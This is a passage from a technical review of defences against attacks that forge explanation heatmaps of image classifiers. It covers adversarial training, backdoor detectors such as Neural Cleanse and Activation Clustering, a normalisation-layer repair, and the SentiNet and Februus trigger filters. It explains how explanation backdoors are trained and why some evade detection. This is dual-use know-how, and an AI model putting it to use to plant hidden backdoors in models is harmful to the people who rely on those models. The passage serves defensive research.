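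| No defence | 0.0% | 0.000 | 0.0% | 99.8% | 0.0% | 0.337 |
| PGD-AT | 35.0% | 0.017 | 35.1% | 0.1% | 35.0% | 0.023 |
| TRADES | 31.2% | 0.016 | 31.5% | 0.0% | 31.4% | 0.029 |
| MART | 38.0% | 0.017 | 38.0% | 0.1% | 38.0% | 0.021 |
| X-PGD-AT | 36.7% | 0.012 | 26.0% | 0.5% | 27.6% | 0.042 |
| X-TRADES | 31.8% | 0.009 | 29.2% | 0.0% | 31.0% | 0.018 |
| X-MART | 38.2% | 0.019 | 29.5% | 0.0% | 35.7% | 0.019 |
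| RAR | 34.3% | 0.015 | 28.5% | 0.0% | 30.6% | 0.033 |
| ATEX | 2.6% | 0.008 | 3.7% | 22.2% | 3.0% | 0.098 |
| CRC | 1.3% | 0.030 | 1.3% | 31.1% | 1.3% | 0.219 |

Under dual attacks, every form of adversarial training kept the heatmap away from the square. The ordinary methods also kept more labels correct than their explanation-aware counterparts, though the gap was less than half a point for TRADES under the untargeted attack. ATEX and CRC barely protected the predictions, as expected, since they do not train on attacks against labels.

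Ordinary adversarial training leaves its most serious gap against explanation-preserving attacks. MART did best of the three ordinary methods, but its accuracy still fell from 74.6% to 38.0%, which means the attacker flipped about half of its correct predictions. For TRADES, the attacker flipped about three-fifths. The heatmaps barely changed, with a correlation of 0.88 to 0.89 between clean and attacked versions, so an operator looking at them would have had little warning.

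A stable heatmap may hide an attack even when the attacker targets only the prediction. A prediction-only attack moved the heatmaps of undefended models by 0.061 on average and those of PGD-AT models by only 0.035. Part of this drop comes from the many attacks on PGD-AT models that failed to flip the label, and the averages do not separate these from the successful ones.

The prediction-only attack also overstates robustness. PGD-AT kept 45.5% of labels correct against it, compared with 35.0% against the explanation-preserving attack, yet an attacker with an additional goal should not flip more labels than one with a single goal. The prediction-only attack was probably weaker. Hahnemann and colleagues describe it as running for only 7 steps, and even undefended models kept 4.9% of labels correct against it. The 35.0% figure is therefore the better estimate of how well the predictions withstand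 attack.

### Does the defender need to guess the attack?

Adversarial training normally works best against the attacks used in training. In explanation-aware training, the developer also has to guess the attacker's goal and sometimes a target heatmap. The researchers therefore trained models against one goal and tested them against the others. The table gives the results for X-PGD-AT.

| Goal of the attacks in training | Fooling rate, targeted prediction-preserving attack | Vulnerability, untargeted prediction-preserving attack | Accuracy, explanation-preserving attack |
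|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction-only | 0.2% | 0.024 | 27.9% |
| Explanation-preserving | 0.0% | 0.019 | 36.7% |
| Prediction-preserving, targeted | 99.9% | 0.202 | 0.2% |
| Prediction-preserving, untargeted | 99.2% | 0.303 | 0.0% |
| Dual, targeted | 1.3% | 0.042 | 25.7% |
| Dual, untargeted | 1.6% | 0.039 | 27.4% |

X-PGD-AT models trained on prediction-preserving attacks had almost no resistance to those attacks, while models trained on any label-flipping attack resisted them well. RAR showed the same pattern, and X-MART showed a milder form of it.

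These results show that X-PGD-AT and RAR, which failed in the first table, can protect GradCAM heatmaps if the training attacks try to change the predicted labels. One plausible reason for the earlier failures is that a prediction-preserving attack pushes the image towards its correct label, so the classification loss on that image is close to zero and provides little training signal. X-TRADES instead applies the classification loss to the clean image and penalises any change in the probabilities, which may be why it alone succeeded with such attacks. Tuning may also have contributed to the failures, since the researchers say that their search for good training settings did not produce satisfying results in these cases.

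X-TRADES worked only against the kind of attack it was trained on. After training on the targeted prediction-preserving attack, it kept only 2.9% of labels correct under explanation-preserving attacks, which change the label. Its vulnerability to untargeted dual attacks was 0.068.

The choice of target heatmap mattered much less. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained models on dual attacks that highlight one half of the image, then attacked them with the other half as the target. No combination had a fooling rate above 1.0%. The tables include no undefended model for these targets, so it is unclear how easy they would have been to forge without a defence. The annotators also agreed less about what counted as a successful forgery of the left half than about the square.

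### Cost and fairness of the comparison

One pass through the training data took 91 to 96 seconds with the ordinary methods and 589 to 612 seconds with RAR and the explanation-aware versions, about six times as long. Forging heatmaps for training takes many more attack steps, and each step has to compute and differentiate a heatmap.

The other two defences, CRC and ATEX, differ from the ordinary methods more in total training time than in time per pass. CRC took 120 seconds per pass and ATEX 757, and both trained for 200 passes, compared with 10 for the ordinary methods. In total, training took about 15 minutes for PGD-AT, almost 7 hours for CRC and 42 hours for ATEX on the same machine.

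The comparison was uneven because the ordinary methods updated the model after every 128 images and the explanation-aware versions after every 1,000. With 40,000 training images, ten passes give the ordinary methods about 3,130 updates and the explanation-aware versions 400. Parts of the paper suggest that the explanation-aware versions ran for only six passes, which would mean 240 updates. With fewer updates, a model has less opportunity to become robust but also loses less of its original accuracy. This could explain why the explanation-aware versions often had higher clean accuracy and kept fewer labels correct under dual attacks.

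Tuning also differed, in the opposite direction. The researchers tried 30 or 60 combinations of settings for each explanation-aware version and chose the best by a weighted mix of measures that included clean accuracy. They used standard settings for the ordinary methods. For ATEX and CRC, they copied settings from earlier work on other explanation methods, and ATEX's settings came from a different network architecture.

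The paper concludes that ordinary adversarial training is superior to specialised defences. In the thesis's closing chapter, Noppel says more cautiously that the ordinary methods achieve "similar results" with much less computation. The figures better support this cautious claim. In three of the four settings where the attacker alters the heatmap, X-TRADES had a lower average vulnerability than TRADES, and it had higher clean accuracy in all four. A longer and better-tuned run might widen or remove that lead.

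All the models were also tested only at the perturbation limit used in their training. Nobody raised the limit to see whether the attacks would eventually change the heatmaps. Boopathy and colleagues did this with their own defence to check that it was not merely hiding gradients.

### Other explanation methods and larger models

Hahnemann and colleagues expect their findings to generalise to larger datasets and models but did not test this. For gradient-based explanations, the experiments in the previous section allow a rough comparison between ordinary adversarial training and specialised training. Ordinary adversarial training achieved 83% of specialised training's gain over normal training on the flower photographs of Chen and colleagues, and 78% for the ResNet-50 of Mehrpanah and colleagues. Where the specialised method was AdvAAT, the share was about 67% on CIFAR-10 but only 26% on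 digits.

The idea that explanation-aware training adds nothing therefore applies only to GradCAM, and perhaps only to this set of training runs. *Certifiably Robust Interpretation in Deep Learning* (2019) also suggests that such training can help with another explanation method, Simple Gradients. It combined training on attacked images with a penalty on changes in the Simple Gradients heatmaps. Increasing the penalty's weight made the heatmaps significantly more robust and had little effect on accuracy.

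*Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi, 2026) compared normally and adversarially trained networks on small pictures of clothing, CIFAR-10 and Imagenette, using Simple Gradients and Integrated Gradients. Adversarial training made the heatmaps steadier under random noise, but it worsened their relative output stability in all six comparisons. For example, the score for Simple Gradients on CIFAR-10 rose from 2.33 to 2.55, where lower is better.

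This second measure divides the change in the heatmap by the change in the model's raw scores. Suppose adversarial training cuts the change in the heatmap from 4 to 2 and the change in the scores from 2 to 0.5. The ratio then doubles from 2 to 4, although the heatmap has become steadier. A higher, and therefore worse, ratio suggests that adversarial training stabilises outputs more than explanations, as one would expect of a method designed for outputs. It does not mean that heatmaps are easier to forge.

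Bhusal and colleagues reduced the problem by blurring the activation maps after the network's first block during adversarial training. This improved the second measure in every comparison, though only from 2.55 to 2.54 for Simple Gradients on CIFAR-10. The 65 participants in a user study also rated the resulting heatmaps as more sufficient and trustworthy. None of the paper's tests covers an attacker who optimises against the heatmap.

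Adversarial training may reduce accuracy more on larger images. On Imagenette, it lowered accuracy from 96.3% to 70.8%, and the model still classified only 12.2% of attacked images correctly.

Adversarial training also changes the heatmaps for clean images. *How explainable are adversarially-robust CNNs?* (2022) found that heatmaps of robust networks were better at locating the object in a photograph. They also did better on Deletion, which removes the most relevant pixels and measures how far the model's confidence falls, but worse on Insertion, which adds those pixels to an empty image and measures how far it rises. Both scores depend strongly on how confident the model is in general. Lower confidence tends to improve the Deletion score and worsen the Insertion score, so the results for locating objects are easier to interpret.

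Resistance to attack does not make a heatmap reproducible either. *Improving Interpretability in Medical Imaging Diagnosis using Adversarial Training* (2020) trained several models identically except for the random seed, and their heatmaps for the same image differed noticeably. The perturbation size used in training also affected the heatmaps. One size gave relatively clear heatmaps for three images and a noisy one for a fourth. A hospital that retrains its classifier could therefore see different explanations for the same scan without any attack.

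### Why might it work?

Hahnemann and colleagues leave the reason for their result open. One possible explanation lies in how GradCAM works on ResNet20. The network ends by averaging each of its last activation maps into a single number and combining these numbers linearly into class scores. If GradCAM uses those last maps, the gradient of a class score with respect to them is constant, and the heatmap is simply a weighted sum of the maps:

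$$l_c = b_c + \sum_k W_{ck}\,\frac1n\sum_i a_{k,i} \quad\Longrightarrow\quad h_i = \frac1n\sum_k W_{ck}\,a_{k,i}$$

Here $a_{k,i}$ is the value of map $k$ at position $i$, $n$ is the number of positions, $W_{ck}$ is a fixed weight and $b_c$ is a constant. If GradCAM starts from the class probability instead of the raw score, the weights also depend on the probabilities. Either way, the heatmap depends on late activations and predictions, not on the gradient at the input. Adversarial training directly stabilises the predictions and probably also stabilises the activations that produce them.

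Stable predictions alone would not keep the heatmap stable. An attacker could move an activation of 4 from the centre of a map to its corner without changing the average, the score or the label, and the heatmap's highlight would move to the corner too. This account holds only if adversarial training makes individual activations hard to move. Researchers could test this by measuring how much attacks change the final activation maps in normal and robust networks.

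A second possibility is that adversarial training makes the model's surface smoother. For a small perturbation, the loss changes by approximately

$$\ell(x+\delta)-\ell(x) \approx \nabla\ell(x)^{\top}\delta + \tfrac12\,\delta^{\top} H\,\delta$$

where $H$ is now the Hessian of the loss. Training on the worst $\delta$ discourages steep slopes through the first term and strong upward bends through the second. For Simple Gradients, the Hessian bound already links lower curvature to steadier heatmaps. Bhusal and colleagues derive a bound for Integrated Gradients with baseline $u$, in a one-layer model $f(x)=\sigma(w^{\top}x)$ with a smooth activation function $\sigma$. The heatmap changes by at most

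$$\Big(\sup|\sigma'|\,\lVert w\rVert+\tfrac12\sup|\sigma''|\,\lVert w\rVert^2\,\lVert x-u\rVert\Big)\lVert x'-x\rVert$$

This bound also depends on the slope $\sigma'$, so a smaller slope helps Integrated Gradients even if the model's curvature stays the same. As with the Hessian bound, rescaling can undo part of the gain.

Robust networks also tend to have gradients that look like the input image. *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability* (2019) shows that the link is exact for linear models. If a two-class model computes $w^{\top}x$ and chooses the class by its sign, the smallest perturbation that flips the label has size

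$$\frac{|w^{\top}x|}{\lVert w\rVert}$$

The same expression measures how closely the image aligns with the gradient $w$. For an image of a given brightness, a more robust model must therefore have a gradient that resembles the image more closely. This link weakens as networks become less linear. Where it holds, it should also make the heatmap more stable, because a small perturbation barely changes the image and so should barely change the gradient.

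*Robust Explainability* (2021), a tutorial on gradient-based attribution, describes related work in which adversarial training moved gradients closer to the sheet of real images. This would remove some of the arbitrary off-sheet component that Carbone and colleagues cancelled by averaging many networks. Networks trained with a limit on the perturbation's total size were better at emphasising important features, while those trained with a limit on each pixel's change were better at identifying unimportant ones.

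Training against perturbations with a per-pixel limit, as in the 2026 comparison, may also concentrate the heatmap. For a linear score $w^{\top}x$, the worst perturbation within this limit changes the score by $\epsilon\lVert w\rVert_1$, so training against it favours weights whose absolute values have a small sum, with many close to zero. *Concise Explanations of Neural Networks using Adversarial Training* (2018) proves that such training tends to produce sparse Integrated Gradients explanations in one-layer models, and finds the same effect in convolutional networks. If a model gives almost no weight to a patch of background, an attacker may find it harder to make that patch look important.

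CRC's failure suggests that steadier input gradients do not fully explain the GradCAM result, although CRC's random perturbations may not have made those gradients steadier against a real attacker. A direct test would have to attack both the input gradients and the GradCAM heatmaps of the same adversarially trained models.

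## Finding and repairing models with explanation backdoors

Only a developer who controls the training can use adversarial training. Anyone who receives a finished model needs other tools, and researchers have built nearly all of these for backdoors that change predictions. *Backdoor Attacks on the DNN Interpretation System* (Fang and Choromanska, 2020) tests four such tools against explanation backdoors. *Revealing Vulnerabilities of Neural Networks in Parameter Learning* (Kadir, Addluri and Sonntag, 2024) presents a repair designed specifically for explanation backdoors.

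### How the backdoor gets into the model

Noppel, Peter and Wressnegger (2022), in *Backdooring Explainable Machine Learning*, start with a normally trained model and continue its training on a mixture of clean images and images with the trigger. The loss for each image $x$ has two parts:

$$(1-\lambda)\,\mathrm{CE}(f(x),y)+\lambda\,d\big(h(x),r_x\big)$$

The first part is the usual classification loss for the label $y$. The second is the distance between the model's heatmap and the heatmap $r_x$ that the attacker wants for this image, and $\lambda$ balances the two. For clean images, $y$ is the correct label and $r_x$ is the original model's heatmap. For images with the trigger, both depend on the attacker's goal:

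| Attacker's goal | Label taught for triggered images | Heatmap taught for triggered images |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction-preserving | Correct label | Attacker's target |
| Dual | Attacker's class | Attacker's target |
| Explanation-preserving | Attacker's class | Original heatmap for the image without the trigger |

Tests on clean images reveal little, because the attacker trains the model to give these images normal labels and heatmaps. The attacker also needs control over the loss, so they usually train the model privately and hand over only the finished weights, leaving the defender with no training data to inspect.

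Fang and Choromanska use a similar loss but study only prediction-preserving backdoors. Their triggers cover the whole picture and look harmless. For bird photographs, the trigger is a popular photo filter, and for chest X-rays, it is the faint pattern of lines that appears when someone photographs a screen. One version of the attack makes the heatmap highlight the picture's border, and another makes it suppress the pixels that were originally most relevant. They also backdoor a small network that predicts credit card defaults. When a customer's education and marital status are both "unknown", sex becomes the most important feature in the explanation, in place of credit limit and payment history.

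On images, Fang and Choromanska forged heatmaps from GradCAM, Simple Gradients and VisualBackProp, a method that combines activation maps from successive layers without using gradients. The fooling rate was 84% to almost 100% for GradCAM, 77% to almost 100% for VisualBackProp and 44% to 79% for Simple Gradients. More than 90% of heatmaps for clean images stayed correct. Small differences between the fooling rates mean little, because Fang and Choromanska chose the threshold for a successful forgery by eye, separately for different networks and methods.

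### The traces of an ordinary backdoor

Suppose a model has an ordinary backdoor that makes it label any picture as "cat" if there is a small patch in the corner. The attacker planted the backdoor by adding pictures of dogs and ships to the training data, all with the patch and labelled "cat". Four well-known defences look for different traces of this attack.

Activation Clustering looks for poisoned images in the training data. The images labelled "cat" now include real cats, which the network recognises by their appearance, and patched dogs and ships, which it recognises by the patch. The defender records the activations of the last hidden layer for every image in the class, compresses them to a few dimensions and splits them into two groups. If one group is unusually small or clearly separate, the defender inspects it, removes the poisoned images and retrains the model.

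Spectral Signatures uses the same kind of activations but gives each image a score instead of forming groups. For each class, the defender subtracts the average activations $\bar R$ from the activations $R(x)$ of each image, and finds the direction $v$ in which the differences vary most. The score is

$$\tau(x)=\big((R(x)-\bar R)^{\top}v\big)^2$$

Poisoned images tend to lie far out in this direction, so the defender discards the images with the highest scores and retrains.

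Neural Cleanse needs no training data, only the model and some clean images. For each class $t$, it searches for a pattern $\Delta$ and a mask $m$ that turn clean images into that class while covering as little of the picture as possible:

$$\min_{m,\Delta}\ \sum_x \mathrm{CE}\big(f((1-m)\odot x+m\odot\Delta),\,t\big)+\lambda\lVert m\rVert_1$$

Here $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel. Suppose the median mask size over all classes is 100 pixels, the median deviation from it is 10, and the mask for "cat" covers only the 9 pixels of the patch. Neural Cleanse divides the gap of 91 by 1.4826 times the median deviation, which gives an anomaly index of 6.1. It treats an index above 2 as a sign of a backdoor.

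Fine-pruning assumes that the backdoor occupies spare neurons, which respond to the trigger but are almost inactive on clean images. The defender runs clean images through the network and removes neurons from a late layer, least active first, until accuracy starts to fall. The defender then briefly retrains the network on clean data, which restores the lost accuracy.

These assumptions can fail even for ordinary backdoors. *Expose Before You Defend* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2024) points out that Neural Cleanse works reasonably well against simple fixed triggers but tends to fail if the trigger differs from image to image or slightly warps the picture. Fine-pruning can greatly reduce accuracy when the defender has few clean images, and attackers can design backdoors that withstand it.

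### Four defences against a backdoor that keeps the label

Fang and Choromanska tested Neural Cleanse, Activation Clustering, Fine-pruning and an image-denoising method. They mention Spectral Signatures but report no test of it, although Noppel's thesis lists it among the defences they examined.

Neural Cleanse detected none of the tested models in which a single backdoor forged all three kinds of heatmap. No model reached an anomaly index of 2, the threshold for detection.

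Activation Clustering did better than Fang and Choromanska suggest when they call it "inefficient". They took 320 validation images, each with and without the trigger, and measured how many the method put in the wrong group. Random grouping would misplace about half. The table shows how many of the 24 backdoored models had each share of misplaced images.

| Heatmaps the backdoor forges | Under 5% misplaced | 5% to 30% | Over 30% |
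|---|---|---|---|
| GradCAM | 3 models | 3 models | 0 models |
| All three methods at once | 3 models | 2 models | 1 model |
| Simple Gradients | 0 models | 0 models | 6 models |
| VisualBackProp | 0 models | 0 models | 6 models |

The clustering at least partly separated triggered from clean images in 11 of the 12 models whose backdoors forged GradCAM heatmaps, alone or with other types of heatmap. It separated them in none of the other 12 models. Both groups used the same triggers, a photo filter and a line pattern, so the triggers alone cannot explain the separation.

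A likely reason is how GradCAM works. Its heatmap is a weighted sum of late activation maps, so an attacker has to change those maps, which feed the last hidden layer. Simple Gradients depends on the slope of the output at the input, which an attacker can change while barely changing the activations. VisualBackProp also uses earlier layers, so an attacker can make changes there instead.

The test favoured the defender, however, because half of the images carried the trigger. The result shows that some explanation backdoors leave a trace in the activations, but a defender who receives only the finished model has no triggered images and so could not see it.

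Fang and Choromanska found that fine-pruning did not remove the backdoors. With border attacks, the fooling rate stayed high as long as the model remained accurate. With suppression attacks, it sometimes rose as they pruned more neurons. This is unsurprising for VisualBackProp, because they pruned only the last hidden layer, which VisualBackProp does not rely on. They describe pruning but no retraining afterwards, so their experiment covers only half of fine-pruning.

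Retraining would not directly penalise the forged explanations, because it uses clean images and the classification loss, and a prediction-preserving backdoor already gives the correct label with and without the trigger. Further training may still weaken the forgery by accident. Noppel expected in 2024 that fine-pruning would work, but in 2026 called the question open. Fang and Choromanska's result supports that change, but only for prediction-preserving backdoors. None of these studies tested fine-pruning on a backdoor that changes both the label and the heatmap.

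The denoising method cleans the input and does not change the model. Total-variation denoising replaces each image with one that stays close to the original but has smaller differences between neighbouring pixels, which smooths away fine patterns. Fang and Choromanska applied it to the X-rays as strongly as they could while keeping the model's AUROC at 0.80 or above. AUROC is the probability that the model ranks a random scan with a disease above a random scan without it. The table gives the fooling rates before and after denoising.

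| Heatmaps the backdoor forges | Border attack: before | Border attack: after | Suppression attack: before | Suppression attack: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GradCAM | 83.7% | 17.5% | 88.0% | 53.8% |
| Simple Gradients | 75.0% | 19.6% | 63.1% | 27.1% |
| VisualBackProp | 94.0% | 15.7% | 99.2% | 73.7% |
| All three methods (average) | 92.1% | 30.0% | 97.3% | 77.9% |

This is a substantial effect for a defence that makes no use of explanations, and it lowered the AUROC on clean scans by only 0.01 to 0.03. But a lower fooling rate for the border attack shows only that the heatmap no longer highlights the border, not that the correct heatmap has returned.

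The benefit also depends on the trigger. Smoothing removes thin lines but not a change of colour, and on the bird pictures the fooling rate for GradCAM stayed above 98%. With smoothing, the share of clean bird pictures whose correct label was among the model's five best guesses still fell by 4 to 8 percentage points.

### A backdoor without a target class

Better tuning would not have helped Neural Cleanse detect prediction-preserving backdoors, because they create no shortcut into any class. In the earlier example, the smallest mask for "cat" would stay near 100 pixels, like the masks for the other classes.

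The trigger was also hard for Neural Cleanse to detect, because a photo filter changes every pixel and Neural Cleanse penalises large masks. It might have missed this trigger even in a backdoor with a target class. The experiment cannot separate the two causes, but the lack of a target class is enough to explain the failure.

A defender could look for a shortcut in the heatmaps instead. In a model with a border attack, one pattern gives very different images nearly the same heatmap. A modified Neural Cleanse could search for such a pattern directly:

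$$\min_{m,\Delta}\ \sum_{x,x'} d\big(h(x_{m,\Delta}),\,h(x'_{m,\Delta})\big)+\lambda\lVert m\rVert_1$$

Here $x_{m,\Delta}$ is the image $x$ with the pattern added. The defender would not need to guess the target heatmap, because the search only checks whether the heatmaps are similar to each other.

This idea has three weaknesses. A bright patch may attract the heatmap in a clean model too, so the defender would have to look for patterns that send the heatmap somewhere other than the pattern. The search would miss suppression attacks and inverted heatmaps, where each image has its own forged heatmap. It would also be slower than the original for gradient-based methods, because it would require second derivatives. The idea remains untested, and Noppel knows of no in-depth work on detecting models with manipulated explanations.

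At least for GradCAM, a defender who can obtain triggered images could also look for the backdoor in the model's activations. Model monitoring might supply these images, and the defender could then run Activation Clustering on the collected inputs instead of on the training data.

Dual and explanation-preserving backdoors should be easier to find, because they have a target class. Forging the heatmap does not increase the input change needed to reach that class, and Neural Cleanse does not use heatmaps, so it should do about as well as against an ordinary backdoor with the same trigger. Noppel likewise assumes that existing detectors would work on explanation-aware manipulations, but names prediction-preserving attacks as the case most in need of a test. Fang and Choromanska's experiments do not settle whether detection works on dual and explanation-preserving backdoors, because all their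 backdoors preserve the prediction.

### Replacing the normalisation layers

Kadir and colleagues remove a part of the network where the backdoor tends to end up, without trying to detect it first. The recipient of any suspect model can do the same if the model has such a part.

That part is batch normalisation, which keeps the values in each channel of a network within a stable range. When the model is in use, a batch-normalisation layer turns a value $z$ into

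$$z_{\text{out}}=\gamma\,\frac{z-\hat\mu}{\sqrt{\hat\sigma^2+\epsilon}}+\beta$$

The mean $\hat\mu$ and variance $\hat\sigma^2$ are running averages from training, $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are a learned scale and shift, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The attacker's training can change all of these except $\epsilon$.

Channel-wise feature normalisation (CFN), the replacement, uses none of them:

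$$z_{\text{out}}=\frac{z-\mu_B}{\sqrt{\sigma_B^2+\epsilon}}$$

For each batch, CFN recomputes the mean $\mu_B$ and variance $\sigma_B^2$ of each channel over all positions in all images. Suppose the trigger raises one channel's average from 0 to 2, and the attacker has set $\gamma$ to 5, which amplifies the difference to 10. In a batch of triggered images, CFN subtracts the 2 and applies no amplification, so later layers no longer receive the signal.

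Kadir and colleagues based this repair on a comparison of 36 backdoored models with their clean originals. In networks with ordinary batch normalisation, the weights of the convolutional layers stayed close to the originals. They changed more if the attacker could not alter $\gamma$ and $\beta$ or if the network had no batch normalisation. The researchers conclude that much of the attack resides in the normalisation layers. If so, this might also help explain why pruning failed. A changed scale or shift affects a whole channel, including channels that the model needs for clean images, so the backdoor need not have spare neurons of its own.

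The repair is meant to counter an attacker who retrains the whole model, including its normalisation layers, and delivers a model with normal accuracy on clean images. The recipient replaces the normalisation layers and doesn't need to retrain the model or know the trigger. Kadir and colleagues tested this on small ResNet models with Noppel's three kinds of backdoor. Besides Simple Gradients and GradCAM, they used Relevance-CAM, which combines class activation maps with relevance propagation.

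The table gives their results on CIFAR-10 for images with the trigger. Heatmap error is the mean squared difference from the clean model's heatmap. Attack success is the share of images that the model assigns to the attacker's class. Each row describes a separate model, and each cell gives the value before and after the repair.

| Attack | Explanation method | Heatmap error | Attack success | Accuracy |
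|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction-preserving | Simple Gradients | 0.13 → 0.03 | – | 82% → 73% |
| Prediction-preserving | GradCAM | 0.33 → 0.05 | – | 89% → 85% |
| Prediction-preserving | Relevance-CAM | 0.28 → 0.02 | – | 89% → 86% |
| Dual | Simple Gradients | 0.21 → 0.03 | 100% → 4% | 10% → 75% |
| Dual | GradCAM | 0.35 → 0.04 | 100% → 1% | 10% → 84% |
| Dual | Relevance-CAM | 0.30 → 0.02 | 100% → 1% | 10% → 85% |
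| Explanation-preserving | Simple Gradients | 0.01 → 0.03 | 100% → 3% | 10% → 41% |
| Explanation-preserving | GradCAM | 0.02 → 0.03 | 100% → 0% | 10% → 83% |
| Explanation-preserving | Relevance-CAM | 0.01 → 0.02 | 100% → 1% | 10% → 89% |

For GradCAM and Relevance-CAM, the repair removed nearly all of the forgery and restored most of the labels. A defence built for explanation backdoors therefore protected predictions as well. Against explanation-preserving attacks, the repair improved only the labels, since the heatmaps were almost correct beforehand and became slightly worse. On a second dataset, of German traffic signs, the repaired GradCAM and Relevance-CAM models labelled 94% to 96% of triggered images correctly.

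The repair worked much less well for Simple Gradients. On the traffic signs, one repaired model labelled only 10% of triggered images correctly, down from 80% before the repair. Another still assigned 57% of them to the attacker's class. The low heatmap errors in the table also make the repair look more effective than it was. Kadir and colleagues trained further backdoors using a measure of structural difference, which compares patterns of light and dark instead of single pixels. For Simple Gradients, the repair reduced this difference only from 0.50 to about 0.40 against prediction-preserving and dual attacks. They attribute this to the instability of the explanation method.

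The effect on clean images is less certain. For prediction-preserving attacks, the paper reports 91% accuracy on clean images before and after the repair in every case. This is surprising because the network learned its other weights together with the scales and shifts that the repair discards. For the other two attacks, the paper reports how the clean heatmaps changed but not the clean accuracy.

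Kadir and colleagues also trained models with Softplus as an alternative defence, and all three attacks still worked. But the attacks meant to preserve predictions failed to do so, leaving these models with only 10% to 38% accuracy on triggered images. The clean heatmaps had also changed noticeably. An attentive recipient might well have rejected such models, so the comparison is a poor guide to how well Softplus protects against a stealthy backdoor.

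### What happens in a mixed batch

CFN computes its statistics from the current batch, so the label and heatmap for one image depend on the images processed with it. Kadir and colleagues recommend batches of more than five images. In their test of a dual attack, attack success and heatmap error were low even for single images, but accuracy was adequate only with the larger batches.

They report results for clean and triggered test images separately, but an attacker may submit one triggered image among many clean ones. In the example above, the trigger raised the average of one channel from 0 to 2. If only one image in a batch of ten carries the trigger, the batch average rises to 0.2, and subtracting it leaves 1.8 of the original 2. The repair then loses one of its two effects, but it may still work because it also removes the attacker's amplification. Tests with mixed batches would show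 how much this matters. Processing each image alone would avoid the problem but reduce accuracy somewhat.

### An attacker who expects the repair

An attacker who knows about the repair would try to keep the backdoor out of the normalisation layers. Kadir and colleagues simulated two such attackers. One changed only the weights outside those layers, and the model's clean accuracy fell from 91% to 11.5%. The other used CFN while training the backdoor, so that the forgery would survive the swap. Clean accuracy was then 12.5% with batch normalisation and 47% with CFN. They conclude that a simple accuracy test would detect both attacks.

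Another of their experiments weakens that conclusion. They attacked models with no batch normalisation, or with fixed scale and shift, and the attacks on the label succeeded on 86% to 100% of triggered images. The researchers say that such attacks are relatively easy. The paper gives no clean accuracy for these models, so some of them may have been useless for normal work. Still, the experiment shows that a backdoor does not depend on trainable normalisation layers.

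The collapse in accuracy also looks more like a failed attack than a limit on what attackers can do. The attacker's loss penalises wrong labels on clean images, so near-chance accuracy suggests that the models ran under different conditions in training and testing. A competent attacker would notice this and adjust the training.

Such an attacker could also train one model to keep its backdoor under both kinds of normalisation. Adding such conditions to training need not reduce accuracy much. Fang and Choromanska's border attack on one bird classifier forged all three kinds of heatmap at once, with fooling rates of 96% to almost 100%, and clean accuracy fell only from 81.7% to 80.1%. Nobody has reported testing CFN against a model trained to survive it, and Noppel considers it an open question whether the repair works against an attacker who anticipates it. Until someone runs that test, the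 repair is best seen as protection against existing backdoors whose makers did not expect it.

It also applies only to networks with batch normalisation. Most transformers use a different kind of normalisation, and Kadir and colleagues leave models without batch normalisation to future work.

### Checking training data, and newer detectors

A defender who trains the model can check the data first, but which checks would help depends on what the poisoned data contain. In a composite attack, the poisoned data introduce only an ordinary backdoor, so Activation Clustering and Spectral Signatures should find the usual traces. This expectation rests on how the attack works, and no measurement supports it yet.

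Poisoned data that directly teach the model a false explanation are a harder case. If the poisoned images keep their correct labels, they need not form a separate group within any class. This kind of poisoning can also target LIME and SHAP.

Class Artifact Compensation, an existing check that relies on heatmaps, computes a heatmap for every training image, groups similar heatmaps and shows the defender which regions each group highlights. This can reveal that a model recognises a class by a watermark or a patch. Noppel leaves open how far forged heatmaps could hide this reliance.

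Newer detectors have so far focused mainly on ordinary backdoors. Li and colleagues first make the model forget its normal task by training it to make mistakes on a few clean images. The backdoor is largely independent of that task, so it remains and becomes easier to find. Neural Cleanse then detects more backdoors and identifies the attacker's class more easily. Li and colleagues tested this approach on ten attacks on image models and six on text models, all of which aim at a target label.

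The same method might work unchanged for dual and explanation-preserving backdoors, because a trigger still leads to one class. A prediction-preserving backdoor does not link the trigger to a class, so once the model has lost its ability to classify, it should label triggered images as poorly as clean ones. The trigger might still produce the forged heatmap, but a defender would have to compare heatmaps to notice it, and the method only searches for target labels.

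## Trigger filters that rely on heatmaps

Even an undetected backdoor does nothing until someone places its trigger in a picture, so an operator can keep using a suspect model and screen its inputs. SentiNet and Februus, two filters built against ordinary backdoors, both use GradCAM to find the trigger. If a patch in the corner makes a model label a dog "automobile", the heatmap for "automobile" normally highlights the patch, and the filter can test that region or remove it.

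### SentiNet: cutting out the region and testing it

*SentiNet* (Chou, Tramèr and Pellegrino, 2018) describes a filter for attacks that occupy a small region of a picture and work on any picture. These include backdoor triggers and adversarial patches, which are stickers that fool even a model nobody has tampered with.

SentiNet divides the picture into segments, has the model classify each one separately, and records the two most confident classes other than the one predicted for the whole picture. For the dog with the patch, "dog" would probably be one of them. SentiNet then computes a GradCAM heatmap for the predicted class, "automobile", and keeps every pixel that scores at least 15% of the maximum. This region may include the dog as well as the patch, so SentiNet also produces narrower versions by subtracting the regions that GradCAM highlights for the two recorded classes.

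It then pastes the cut-out onto a set of clean pictures and counts how many the model now labels "automobile". A large cut-out could change labels by covering the object, so SentiNet repeats the test with random noise in the same shape and records the model's average confidence. A trigger changes most labels even though it is small enough that noise in the same shape leaves the model confident. SentiNet compares both numbers with those for clean inputs and rejects the picture if they are unusual. The operator needs some clean pictures but no example of an attack.

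On a face-recognition network with a backdoor, SentiNet caught 365 of 368 successful attacks and wrongly rejected one of 400 clean pictures. It did worse on a road-sign detector, where it caught 85% of the attacks and rejected 13% of the clean signs. Chou and colleagues attribute this to coarser heatmaps. They also filmed a banana next to a printed adversarial patch, and SentiNet caught the attack in 94% of the frames.

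### Februus: removing the region and repainting it

*Februus* (Doan, Abbasnejad and Ranasinghe, 2019) describes a filter that repairs every input without first deciding whether it is malicious, because a self-driving car, for example, cannot just reject a picture of a stop sign.

Februus computes the GradCAM heatmap for the predicted class, scales it from 0 to 1, and covers the parts of the picture where it exceeds a threshold with a box of neutral colour. A generative network then fills in the covered area. During its training, two other networks assess whether its results look real, one using the whole picture and the other using only the repainted part. This training needs only unlabelled clean pictures with random holes in them. The model then classifies the repaired picture.

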